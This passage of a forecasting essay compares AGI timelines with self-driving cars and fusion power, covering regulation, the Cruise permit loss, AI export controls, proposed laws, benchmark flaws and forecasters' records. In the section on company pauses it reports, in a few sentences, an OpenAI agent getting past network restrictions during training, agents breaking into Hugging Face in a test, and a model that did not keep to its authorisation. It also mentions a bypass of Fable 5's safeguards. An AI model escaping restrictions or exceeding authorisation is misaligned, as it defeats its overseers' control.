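| Arizona | March 2018, no permit needed | Phoenix suburbs, October 2020 (Waymo) | 2½ years |
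| California | April 2018, with permits | San Francisco, early 2022 (Cruise) | 4 years |
| Florida | July 2019, no permit needed | Miami, January 2026 (Waymo) | 6½ years |

California had the strictest rules of the four states, yet it got driverless taxis before Texas and Florida. Arizona got them about 16 months before California, but the wide, dry streets of suburban Phoenix are also much easier to drive on than San Francisco's hills. Even if permits caused the whole gap, 16 months is short compared with the eleven years Google and Waymo took to open their first driverless service.

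Regulators clearly caused some delays. In 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission twice postponed its vote on letting Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The vote moved from 29 June to 10 August, which delayed the companies by six weeks.

Regulation made little difference to when the first city got driverless taxis, but it has had more effect on how far they spread. New York's law requires a person in the driver's seat, and in February 2026 the governor dropped a plan to allow driverless taxis outside New York City. A forecast of when most big American cities will have driverless taxis has to account for such laws.

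### How Cruise lost its permits

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees met officials the next day and played them a video. The Department of Motor Vehicles later said the video had ended before the dragging, while Cruise said it had shown everything. A law firm that Cruise hired found that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video over a bad internet connection and had not told the officials about the dragging.

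On 24 October the department immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and thought Cruise had misrepresented what they could do. Cruise had won permission to charge for rides at all hours only eleven weeks earlier. Two days after the suspension, Cruise also stopped its driverless cars in other states, though no regulator there had ordered it to. It never carried passengers without a driver again, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the next year.

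Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand, so the suspension removed one company from the market without stopping the technology. Regulation alone is also hard to blame for the loss of Cruise's service. The department acted because Cruise's software had misjudged an unusual crash and because officials no longer trusted the company. They could not have waited for statistical proof of safety, which would have taken hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

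### Licensing a fusion plant

For most of the decades when forecast dates for fusion power slipped, American companies had no commercial fusion licence to apply for. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear power plants, asserted its authority over commercial fusion in 2009 but told its staff not to write rules until the technology was closer. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes First Dedicated Regulatory Framework for Commercial Fusion Machines*, the commissioners later had three options. They could regulate fusion machines much as they regulate reactors, treat them as places that handle radioactive by-products, or combine the two approaches. In April 2023 they voted unanimously for the by-product approach, and Congress backed the decision with a law in 2024.

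The by-product rules that the NRC applies to fusion also cover radioactive material in medicine, industry and research. Foley Hoag's *Fusion Update* (2026) explains that a licence under these rules covers radiation protection, staff training, record-keeping and the eventual dismantling of the site, but not the detailed construction and operating requirements for fission plants. Fusion doesn't need those requirements because it involves no chain reaction. If the plasma cools or escapes, the reaction stops, so the plant can't melt down. The applicant has to keep radiation doses below set limits but can largely choose how to design the machine.

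The NRC published its detailed rule as a proposal in February 2026, took comments until 27 May, and had not finalized it by early September. Companies don't have to wait for it, though, because many states can license radioactive materials themselves under agreements with the NRC. Tennessee licensed Type One Energy on 31 August, less than three months after the state's own fusion rules took effect. According to Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026), the company can now break ground on a prototype, which it plans to follow with a 400-megawatt power plant. It expects that plant to be fully running by 2034, about eight years after it got its first licence.

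The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Bringing Fusion Energy to the Grid* describes obstacles that a licence doesn't remove. Fusion companies estimate that they need over $77 billion more to reach the market. Tritium is also scarce. About 30 fission reactors make the world's supply, which is less than four kilograms a year. A plant that released one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms a year, so it would have to make nearly all its own.

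ITER is a partial exception. In January 2022 the French nuclear safety authority refused to let ITER's builders start welding the main vessel together until they answered questions about radiation shielding and the weight the building could bear. But the builders also discovered defects in the vessel sections and cooling pipes, which they had to repair before continuing.

Licensing could still become a serious obstacle once someone has a working plant. Under the rules for fission, the first commercial plant might have spent years in review. So far, though, regulators have caused little of fusion's delay, and AI's freedom from regulators fails condition (a) in the comparison with fusion.

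### Building AI and using it

No authority in the United States or the European Union has to approve the training of an AI model, but the EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models there. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by inspecting the model, fining the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and ordering it to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers are closer to a car recall than to a licence, because the company can release the model before the Commission acts.

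New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor had that ban removed in negotiations. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in October 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), although legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 bills about AI.

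Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion. Chinese laboratories have still released new models quickly, so requiring approval doesn't always cause much delay.

Many professions also have regulatory gates. In the United States, software that diagnoses disease needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration, which in 2018 authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. Only licensed people can represent a client in court or sign a company's audit. States have started to regulate AI differently from one another, much as they did with self-driving cars. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, while Utah began letting an AI system renew some prescriptions in January 2026.

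Rules like these could keep AI out of some jobs for decades without making it less able to do them, so they would delay the use of AI much more than they would delay AGI itself.

Restrictions on building data centres could affect AI's capabilities too. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that in the November 2026 elections, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. A company refused permission in one place can try another, as Uber did when it moved its self-driving cars to Arizona, but if it is refused in enough places, it will have less compute for training.

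### The freeze of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that invited AI companies to show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The arrangement was voluntary and gave officials no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). But ten days later the government used its powers over exports to take two models off the market.

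The order prohibited Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government seemed to be reacting to a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. According to the company, people had used it to find only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. A senior official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

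The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, and he kept the option of reimposing the controls.

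OpenAI was also affected. In late June it released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI described this as voluntary, but Tom's Hardware cites unnamed sources who say Lutnick had called Sam Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. The public launch followed about two weeks later, on 9 July, according to the schedule in Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

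For a few weeks, the American government decided when the public could use the best models from the country's two leading laboratories, though no law was designed for that purpose. The delays were too short to have much effect on the date of AGI. Longer reviews might not have much effect either, if they apply only to releases. Suppose a laboratory takes six months to build each model and is ten models away from AGI. If officials review every finished model for 30 days while the laboratory works on the next one, the public gets AGI 30 days late. If the laboratory has to stop training for 30 days each time, AGI itself arrives ten months late. Release reviews could also delay AGI itself if they cost the laboratory enough revenue, but it could still use its newest models for its own research during the reviews.

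### The gates that Congress is considering

The same elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027, and several proposals would let officials stop a model:

- Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft in which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.
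- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. It was still in committee in late November.
- Negotiators in the Senate want a power to block unsafe models and a legal duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would also override state AI laws.
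- Representative Pramila Jayapal wants every AI company to hold a public charter, with Congress itself approving those worth $1 billion or more. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that this is an outline and that she has not introduced a bill.

Jayapal's plan comes closest to a true licence, and it is probably the least likely to pass. Any bill also needs the president's signature, unless Congress can override his veto, and he prefers what he calls "self-policing". In September 2026 he and six technology companies signed an accord on safety controls and outside audits, but the accord has no formal means of enforcement.

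Most of these proposals concern models that people outside the company can use. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says the Kill Switch Act would cover only models that a company offers to others and that earned it at least $500 million the year before. Read literally, the act would exclude a new model in its first year. It would also exclude the incident that preceded the bill, in which agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. A laboratory could therefore build an AGI and use it privately before the act applied.

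One proposal does cover work inside the laboratories. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build new AI with little human involvement. Officials would learn about a new model from the audit before anyone tried to sell it, though the audit would not be an approval.

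### Companies that stopped themselves

The clearest interruptions to *building* AI in 2026 came from the laboratories. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training, and the company then said it would pause other work that let its most capable models use tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

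OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 by the end of November, so shelving the earlier model did not stop its releases for long. A company can end its own pause at any time, and has a strong reason to if its rivals keep training. But the pauses began because a system did something its makers hadn't intended, the same kind of problem that led to Cruise losing its permits. A serious enough accident could lead governments to make pauses compulsory.

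A compulsory pause could also affect AI more than any state's decision affected self-driving. Waymo could open in Phoenix while California was still writing its rules, but the US government took Fable 5 away from customers all over the world with one letter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies, so the government could stop all three at once. It couldn't order Chinese laboratories to stop, or recall the models whose weights they have already published.

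## Measuring progress in public

Anyone can test an AI model with published weights, and anyone with a subscription can test most of the other leading models. Defenders of early AGI dates think this makes AI easier to forecast, because outsiders can check its progress without relying on a company's claims. But self-driving companies and fusion laboratories also published measurements for years, and people who extrapolated from them still got the dates wrong.

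### California's score for self-driving cars

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report their disengagements every year. A disengagement happens when the car's system hands control to the safety driver or the driver takes it. Dividing the miles driven by the number of disengagements gives a simple score, and Waymo usually had one of the best.

| Year to November | Waymo's test miles in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
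|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 352,545 | 63 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | about 1.2 million | about 110 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | about 1.45 million | 110 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | about 629,000 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | about 2.3 million | 292 | 7,965 |

The first two rows come from Engadget's *Google's self-driving cars are getting better at autonomy* (2017), the third from The Robot Report (2018), and the score for 2018 from a post by Waymo (2019). The score for 2020 comes from Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021), and the rest come from the state's reports. The score rose 24-fold between 2015 and 2020, nearly doubling each year on average.

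Keeney (2018), in *Why Has Waymo Taken So Long to Commercialize Autonomous Taxis?*, extrapolated these scores for the investment firm ARK Invest. Ordinary cars break down about once every 50,000 miles and crash about once every 240,000. She reasoned that passengers would accept a driverless car that got stuck and called for help once every 50,000 miles, and failed to detect its own mistake once every 240,000. Waymo's cars were driving about 5,000 miles between disengagements of any kind. She projected that if they kept improving at their 2015 to 2016 rate, with a small allowance for harder problems, they would be ready for commercial service by 2019.

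Keeney could see that the improvement had stalled, because the score rose by only 9% from 2016 to 2017. At that rate Waymo would have needed another 25 years to reach 50,000 miles, compared with about a year and a half at the previous year's rate. She considered the possibility that driverless taxis would not be ready until the early 2020s at best, but rejected it, partly because Waymo might be seeking out difficult roads to find faults. That forecast turned out to be closer than the one she preferred. Waymo opened its driverless service in October 2020, when its Californian score was about 30,000 miles, so the 50,000-mile threshold was wrong too.

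Even the 9% change may have been noise. If disengagements happen at random, a count of 63 typically varies by about 8 either way and a count of 124 by about 11. Together these make the change uncertain by about 15%, so nobody could tell from the two counts whether the cars had improved. Sceptics also used these figures. Techdirt's *Slowing Down Driverless Cars Would Be A Fatal Mistake* replies to a critic who took the 63 disengagements of 2017 as evidence that the cars were less safe than human drivers and improving more slowly than their promoters claimed.

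The companies also chose where to test. In 2016 Waymo drove most of its Californian miles on surface streets in and around Mountain View, according to Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements* (2017). The next year it tested much more around Phoenix, where it planned to open its service. Claims Journal's *Waymo Robot Cars Need Little Human Help as GM Makes Big Leap* (2018) pointed out that other states attracted companies by not asking for disengagement reports, so the public had no score for Phoenix. In 2021 Waymo concentrated on San Francisco and its score fell by almost three quarters, although by then it had been carrying passengers near Phoenix without a driver for a year.

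Companies could also largely choose what to count. Waymo said in its filing for 2016 that it tested to gather data rather than to minimise disengagements, and that it used its own process to decide which ones might matter for safety. Bryant Walker Smith, a professor at the University of South Carolina, said in IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that he would want to know whether the car could have dealt with some of these failures itself by pulling over. Apple, which later abandoned its car, reported stranger figures. Its cars disengaged about every 1.1 miles in 2018, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*. The 64 disengagements it reported for 2019 work out at one every 118 miles, a hundredfold improvement in a year when it drove less than a tenth as far.

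For 2022, Cruise reported nine disengagements in 863,111 miles, or about one every 96,000 miles, a rate more than three times as good as Waymo's best. EnSilica's *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved* also gives the nine disengagements and the mileage. Cruise lost its permits within a year of that reporting period.

Waymo publicised its scores at first, calling its fourfold gain "a marked improvement" (Waymo, 2017) and announcing two years later that it had halved its rate of disengagements. By February 2020 it was saying on Twitter that the measure gave no relevant insight into its cars' abilities. Claims Journal (2020) reported both this and a blog post in which Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Vogt had little to gain by saying so, since Cruise's own score had just risen by 134%.

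### Crash rates, and fusion's open records

Waymo now publishes the crash rates of its driverless cars. By September 2025 its figures covered 127 million miles and showed about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have on surface streets. *Waymo Drivers Are Way Safer (10x) Than Humans* (2025), from the advocacy site Human Progress, reports on the reinsurer Swiss Re's study of insurance claims from 25.3 million driverless miles. Swiss Re found nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than the roughly 78 expected with human drivers, and two injury claims, 92% fewer than the roughly 26 expected.

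These are much better measures than disengagements, because a company can't easily redefine a crash and an insurer that gets the risk wrong loses money. They still don't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because human drivers would have had only about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) concludes that we don't know yet. These measures also came too late for the forecasters of 2016, who were trying to predict when a company would take the driver out. Nobody can measure the crash rate of driverless cars before that happens.

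Fusion researchers have shared their results since 1958, when the American, British and Soviet governments declassified most of their work. Western physicists doubted the temperatures Soviet researchers reported from the T-3 tokamak, so a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed them in 1969. Laboratories later published the figures behind their record triple products, so anyone could plot them.

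Public measurement therefore fails condition (b) for both self-driving cars and fusion power. It can still help AGI forecasters if AI's measurements are better or have shown a different pattern.

### How AI's measurements fail

People outside the laboratories can look up benchmark scores, read reports from independent evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI, and try the products themselves. This gives them far more information than California's one number, and new results come out every few weeks instead of once a year. When an outside evaluator runs the test, the laboratory can't choose easier questions, as a car company could choose easier roads, though the questions are sometimes flawed.

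SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects, in which a model has to change a program so that it passes hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer might score only 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models' training data included some of the problems. A model that can reproduce the official solution from its training data can pass even when the tests reject every other correct answer. The faulty tests lower scores and the exposure in training raises them, and outsiders can't easily tell by how much.

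A benchmark also stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it. Sarma and colleagues found that this often happens within two years of a benchmark's release. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the research-level problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then declared the tier saturated. Even a much better model could now score at most 2.4 points higher. Epoch AI had addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems that June.

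METR's time horizons have a ceiling for a related reason. If a model solves most of even the longest tasks, the point where METR's fitted curve crosses 50% lies beyond them and depends on a handful of results. Suppose a suite has five tasks of about 16 hours, and the curve is as steep as the one through Claude Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons. A model that solved three of the five would have an estimated horizon of about 26 hours, while one that solved four would have an estimated horizon of more than 80. In June 2026 METR said its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

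Trying a product reveals its common failures but few of its rare ones. Templeton (2026), in *Self-driving expert on statistics for Waymo, Tesla*, estimates that human drivers have a minor crash about every 150,000 miles. People who see a car make 200 perfect trips conclude that it is nearly finished, but he reckons it is only 1% of the way there. Someone who has given an AI model 200 tasks and seen no serious mistake has similarly little evidence about its rare failures. The public also can't try a model before its release. For example, OpenAI wrote its 722 mathematics manuscripts with a model that outsiders couldn't use.

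Even a fair test on new questions can differ from real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses RE-Bench, a benchmark METR designed to measure how well models do AI research. Its tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real research can involve millions of lines of code and many pieces of work at once. Experts also disagree about what a good score would imply. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, how much AI research would speed up given several hypothetical test results. The respondents still disagreed significantly.

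### The direction of the errors

Forecasters mostly expected self-driving cars and fusion power too early, but they have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve on many measures.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for the first questions. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across this question and three about benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%.

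In the same tournament, the superforecasters were too optimistic about two industrial technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the real figure was about 10,000. These are only two examples, but they suggest that general caution about technology doesn't explain why the superforecasters were too pessimistic about AI.

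The institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In October 2026, Todd, who took part, scored many of the panel's forecasts and his own. The table combines some of his results with the institute's and with those from a separate survey of 421 people at the start of 2025, which Epoch AI analysed.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
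|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, August 2025) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | 14% (median expert, late 2025) | At least 33%, reached around the end of 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
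| Combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (median of 421 people) | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% | Todd |

The biggest surprise was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 33% at the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 matched it within weeks of the survey. But a reader pointed out that 33% meant 5 problems out of 15. Earlier models had solved only one each, and three between them. Counts this small are as noisy as Waymo's disengagement counts. Todd gives a score of 53% for the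 same benchmark at the end of 2025, perhaps for a different set of problems.

The time-horizon forecast went out of date before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April, when the record time horizon was 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result for Claude Mythos Preview that nearly matched the experts' forecast, more than seven months early.

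Revenue is harder to dismiss than test scores, because a company can't raise it by training on the test. The 421 forecasters started from an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculated that if they had used the correct baseline of $6.4 billion and the threefold growth that the more optimistic forecasters assumed, they would still have predicted only $19.2 billion.

The largest surprise may have come in mathematics, though it is also the least certain. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Todd thinks the solution is probably right but says formal validation could take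 years.

Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated every percentage point on a test as an equal step, when going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Both mistakes are easy to correct, and he says his forecasts improved once he corrected them. If other forecasters do the same, they could stop underestimating AI's progress even if its pace doesn't change.

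Progress in AI can be a real surprise even when the size of the surprise is doubtful, as predictions about AI's forecasting ability show. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. In October 2025, the best model had an average error of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.25 for always answering "50%". By July 2026, AI had probably caught up, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

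But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that developers now know what kind of questions to train for, and that some models copied market forecasts they had been shown. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but its objections are reasonable.

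### Where AI fell short

The 421 people in the 2025 survey were unusually optimistic about AI. Half of them expected machines by 2030 that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low for tests of hacking and computer use, and too high for SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was 88% and the best model scored 80.9%. But 88% may have been out of reach, because OpenAI's audit implies that even a perfect programmer might have scored only 84%.

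The survey's respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the survey's questions than those who expected them later. The 2022 tournament similarly showed no link between short-term accuracy and views about long-term risks, so we can't decide whose AGI date to believe by how well they forecast next year's benchmarks.

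Company leaders did worse than the panels. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven prominent predictions. Of the five it has settled, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The misses include Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site selects the most prominent claims, which are likely to be the least careful.

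AI executives' predictions are the right ones to compare with carmakers' predictions in 2016, since executives made those too. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Claude reached that share in September 2026, a year after the end of his range, and only at Anthropic rather than across the software industry. Todd estimates that what AI executives promised within six months generally took six to eighteen months. Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020 and started with a handful in 2025. AI executives have also been too optimistic, but so far by much less on the claims that people can check.

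*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, was also somewhat early. Todd cites an estimate from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group, that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The exception was revenue, which the scenario underestimated. It gave the leading company a run rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Todd's own revenue forecast was too high. He expected $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI together were at about $131 billion in the autumn.

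AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic output, but Todd and most other forecasters had not expected any by now, so the lack of them doesn't count against their forecasts. The 2030 forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) will be a better test. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the share when surveyed.

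### Whether rising mileage looked the same

A sceptic can reply that self-driving cars also had an impressive public score that kept going up. Waymo's fourfold gain, published in early 2017, would have beaten almost any cautious forecast. Someone scoring forecasts that month might have concluded that people were underestimating self-driving cars, but the first driverless service didn't open for another three and a half years.

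The similarity is weaker over a longer period. Keeney thought Waymo might reach 50,000 miles between failures that the car noticed in 2018, but it averaged 11,017 miles between disengagements of all kinds that year. The measure was rising, but more slowly than Keeney had forecast from it. AI has exceeded forecasts on most of the measures in the table, and it has been surprising forecasters since at least the 2022 tournament. The surprises also include revenue and use at work, which had no equivalent in California's reports. However, we know about driving forecasts mainly from one analyst and a number of executives. Nobody asked a panel of experts in 2016 to predict the next year's disengagements, so we can't be sure that careful forecasters would have overestimated progress.

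The AI abilities that people forecast are also partly selected. Researchers build benchmarks around abilities they can score, and laboratories work hardest on the most closely watched benchmarks, so forecasters who are asked about those benchmarks will see a lot of fast progress. None of the measures in the table would have shown that GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, just as Waymo's Californian score did not show how its cars would cope with 7,000 dark traffic lights.

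## How far the differences should move a forecast

Sceptics who cite self-driving cars and fusion power are forecasting by analogy. They reason that because the builders of those technologies were late, AI's builders probably will be too. Researchers have tested whether people forecast better from analogies if they follow a procedure.

### A procedure for using analogies

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, recommend five steps:

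1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes where that is feasible.
2. She recruits experts who are likely to know of similar cases, preferably at least five of them.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as he can, without worrying yet about how similar they are.
4. He lists how each analogy resembles the situation and how it differs, scores the similarity out of ten, and notes which of the possible outcomes the analogy had.
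5. The administrator, not the expert, derives the forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the most similar analogy.

They tested this on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Guessing would have picked the right outcome 28% of the time. Experts using their own judgement were right 32% of the time, and experts who followed the procedure were right 46% of the time. Those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, though they made only 23 forecasts.

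A longer working paper, Green and Armstrong (2004), gives some of the reasons. Experts were right 38% of the time when they had thought of one analogy and 56% when they had thought of more. In 22 cases, experts also made forecasts that contradicted their own analogies. They were right in 25% of those cases, whereas the fixed rule would have been right in 45%.

Eight conflicts are a small sample, and the experts chose from a list of outcomes instead of naming a date. Still, most arguments about AGI fall well short of this procedure, because people usually offer one or two analogies and know fusion only from reading about it. Karpathy worked on self-driving for five years, so he has the kind of direct experience that was associated with better forecasts. But a list that contains only self-driving and fusion is of little use under any rule, because both were late and the forecast will be "late"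 whichever one the expert considers more similar.

### Choosing the precedents

Green and Armstrong suspect that people without a procedure find one analogy that supports their forecast and then stop looking. One of their examples is the US Environmental Protection Agency's approval of an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Officials relied on a comparison with the Welsh port of Milford Haven, which had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

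Both sides of the AGI debate can find a precedent that suits them. Sceptics cite fusion, while optimists can cite solar panels, which official forecasters repeatedly expected to spread more slowly than they did. Fusion is a famous precedent largely because it is late, so it can't show how often technologies arrive late.

People usually defend such comparisons as taking the "outside view". In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people should stop using the term. It originally meant reference class forecasting, which is judging a project by how often similar projects succeeded rather than by its details. Kokotajlo now hears it applied to extending trends, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound weird, and he guesses that only a fifth of uses involve a reference class.

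Kokotajlo explains why people have so much room to choose the reference class that suits them, though he doesn't accuse them of doing so. He describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, since the cases can be few and the similarities weak. Someone told him that forecasters must use the outside view for AGI because nobody has ever seen it arrive. He thinks this is exactly backwards, because the outside view works best when there are many past cases.

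He also criticises how people who cite self-driving cars often adjust their forecasts. They say that things take longer than expected and lengthen their estimates, but they choose the size of the correction by intuition and don't look for biases in the other direction.

Green and Armstrong retell a story that shows what a proper reference class looks like. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team designing a school course in decision-making. Each member guessed how long they would take to prepare a proposal for the education ministry. The guesses ran from 18 to 30 months, but the team took eight years. After the team had guessed, Kahneman asked a colleague with long experience of such projects how similar teams had done, and the colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years.

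The colleague could remember many teams doing the same job, including the ones that failed, so he could say how often each outcome occurred. Self-driving and fusion are unlike each other, and neither is much like AI. In Kokotajlo's terms they are analogies, and a forecaster can't calculate a success rate from them.

### The five differences side by side

They can still show which of AI's supposed advantages are new. The table marks whether each technology had a given feature, whatever people believed at the time.

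| Feature | Self-driving in 2016 | Fusion around 1980 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded milestones | Present: levels of automation, with the lower ones on sale | Present: a rising triple product | Present: test scores and time horizons |
| Early revenue | Partly present: driver assistance sold, but paid for little of the driverless work | Absent | Present |
| Progress follows compute, or a similar input | Absent: nobody had measured such a law for driving | Present: results rose with larger machines and stronger magnets | Partly present: clear for loss, patchy for tasks, unknown for AGI |
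| No single regulator in the way | Present: a company could move to another state | Present: no regulator was holding up a finished plant | Partly present: no licence, but the US government withdrew two models for 18 days |
| Public measurement | Present: California published yearly scores | Present: laboratories published their results | Present, though many tests have flaws |

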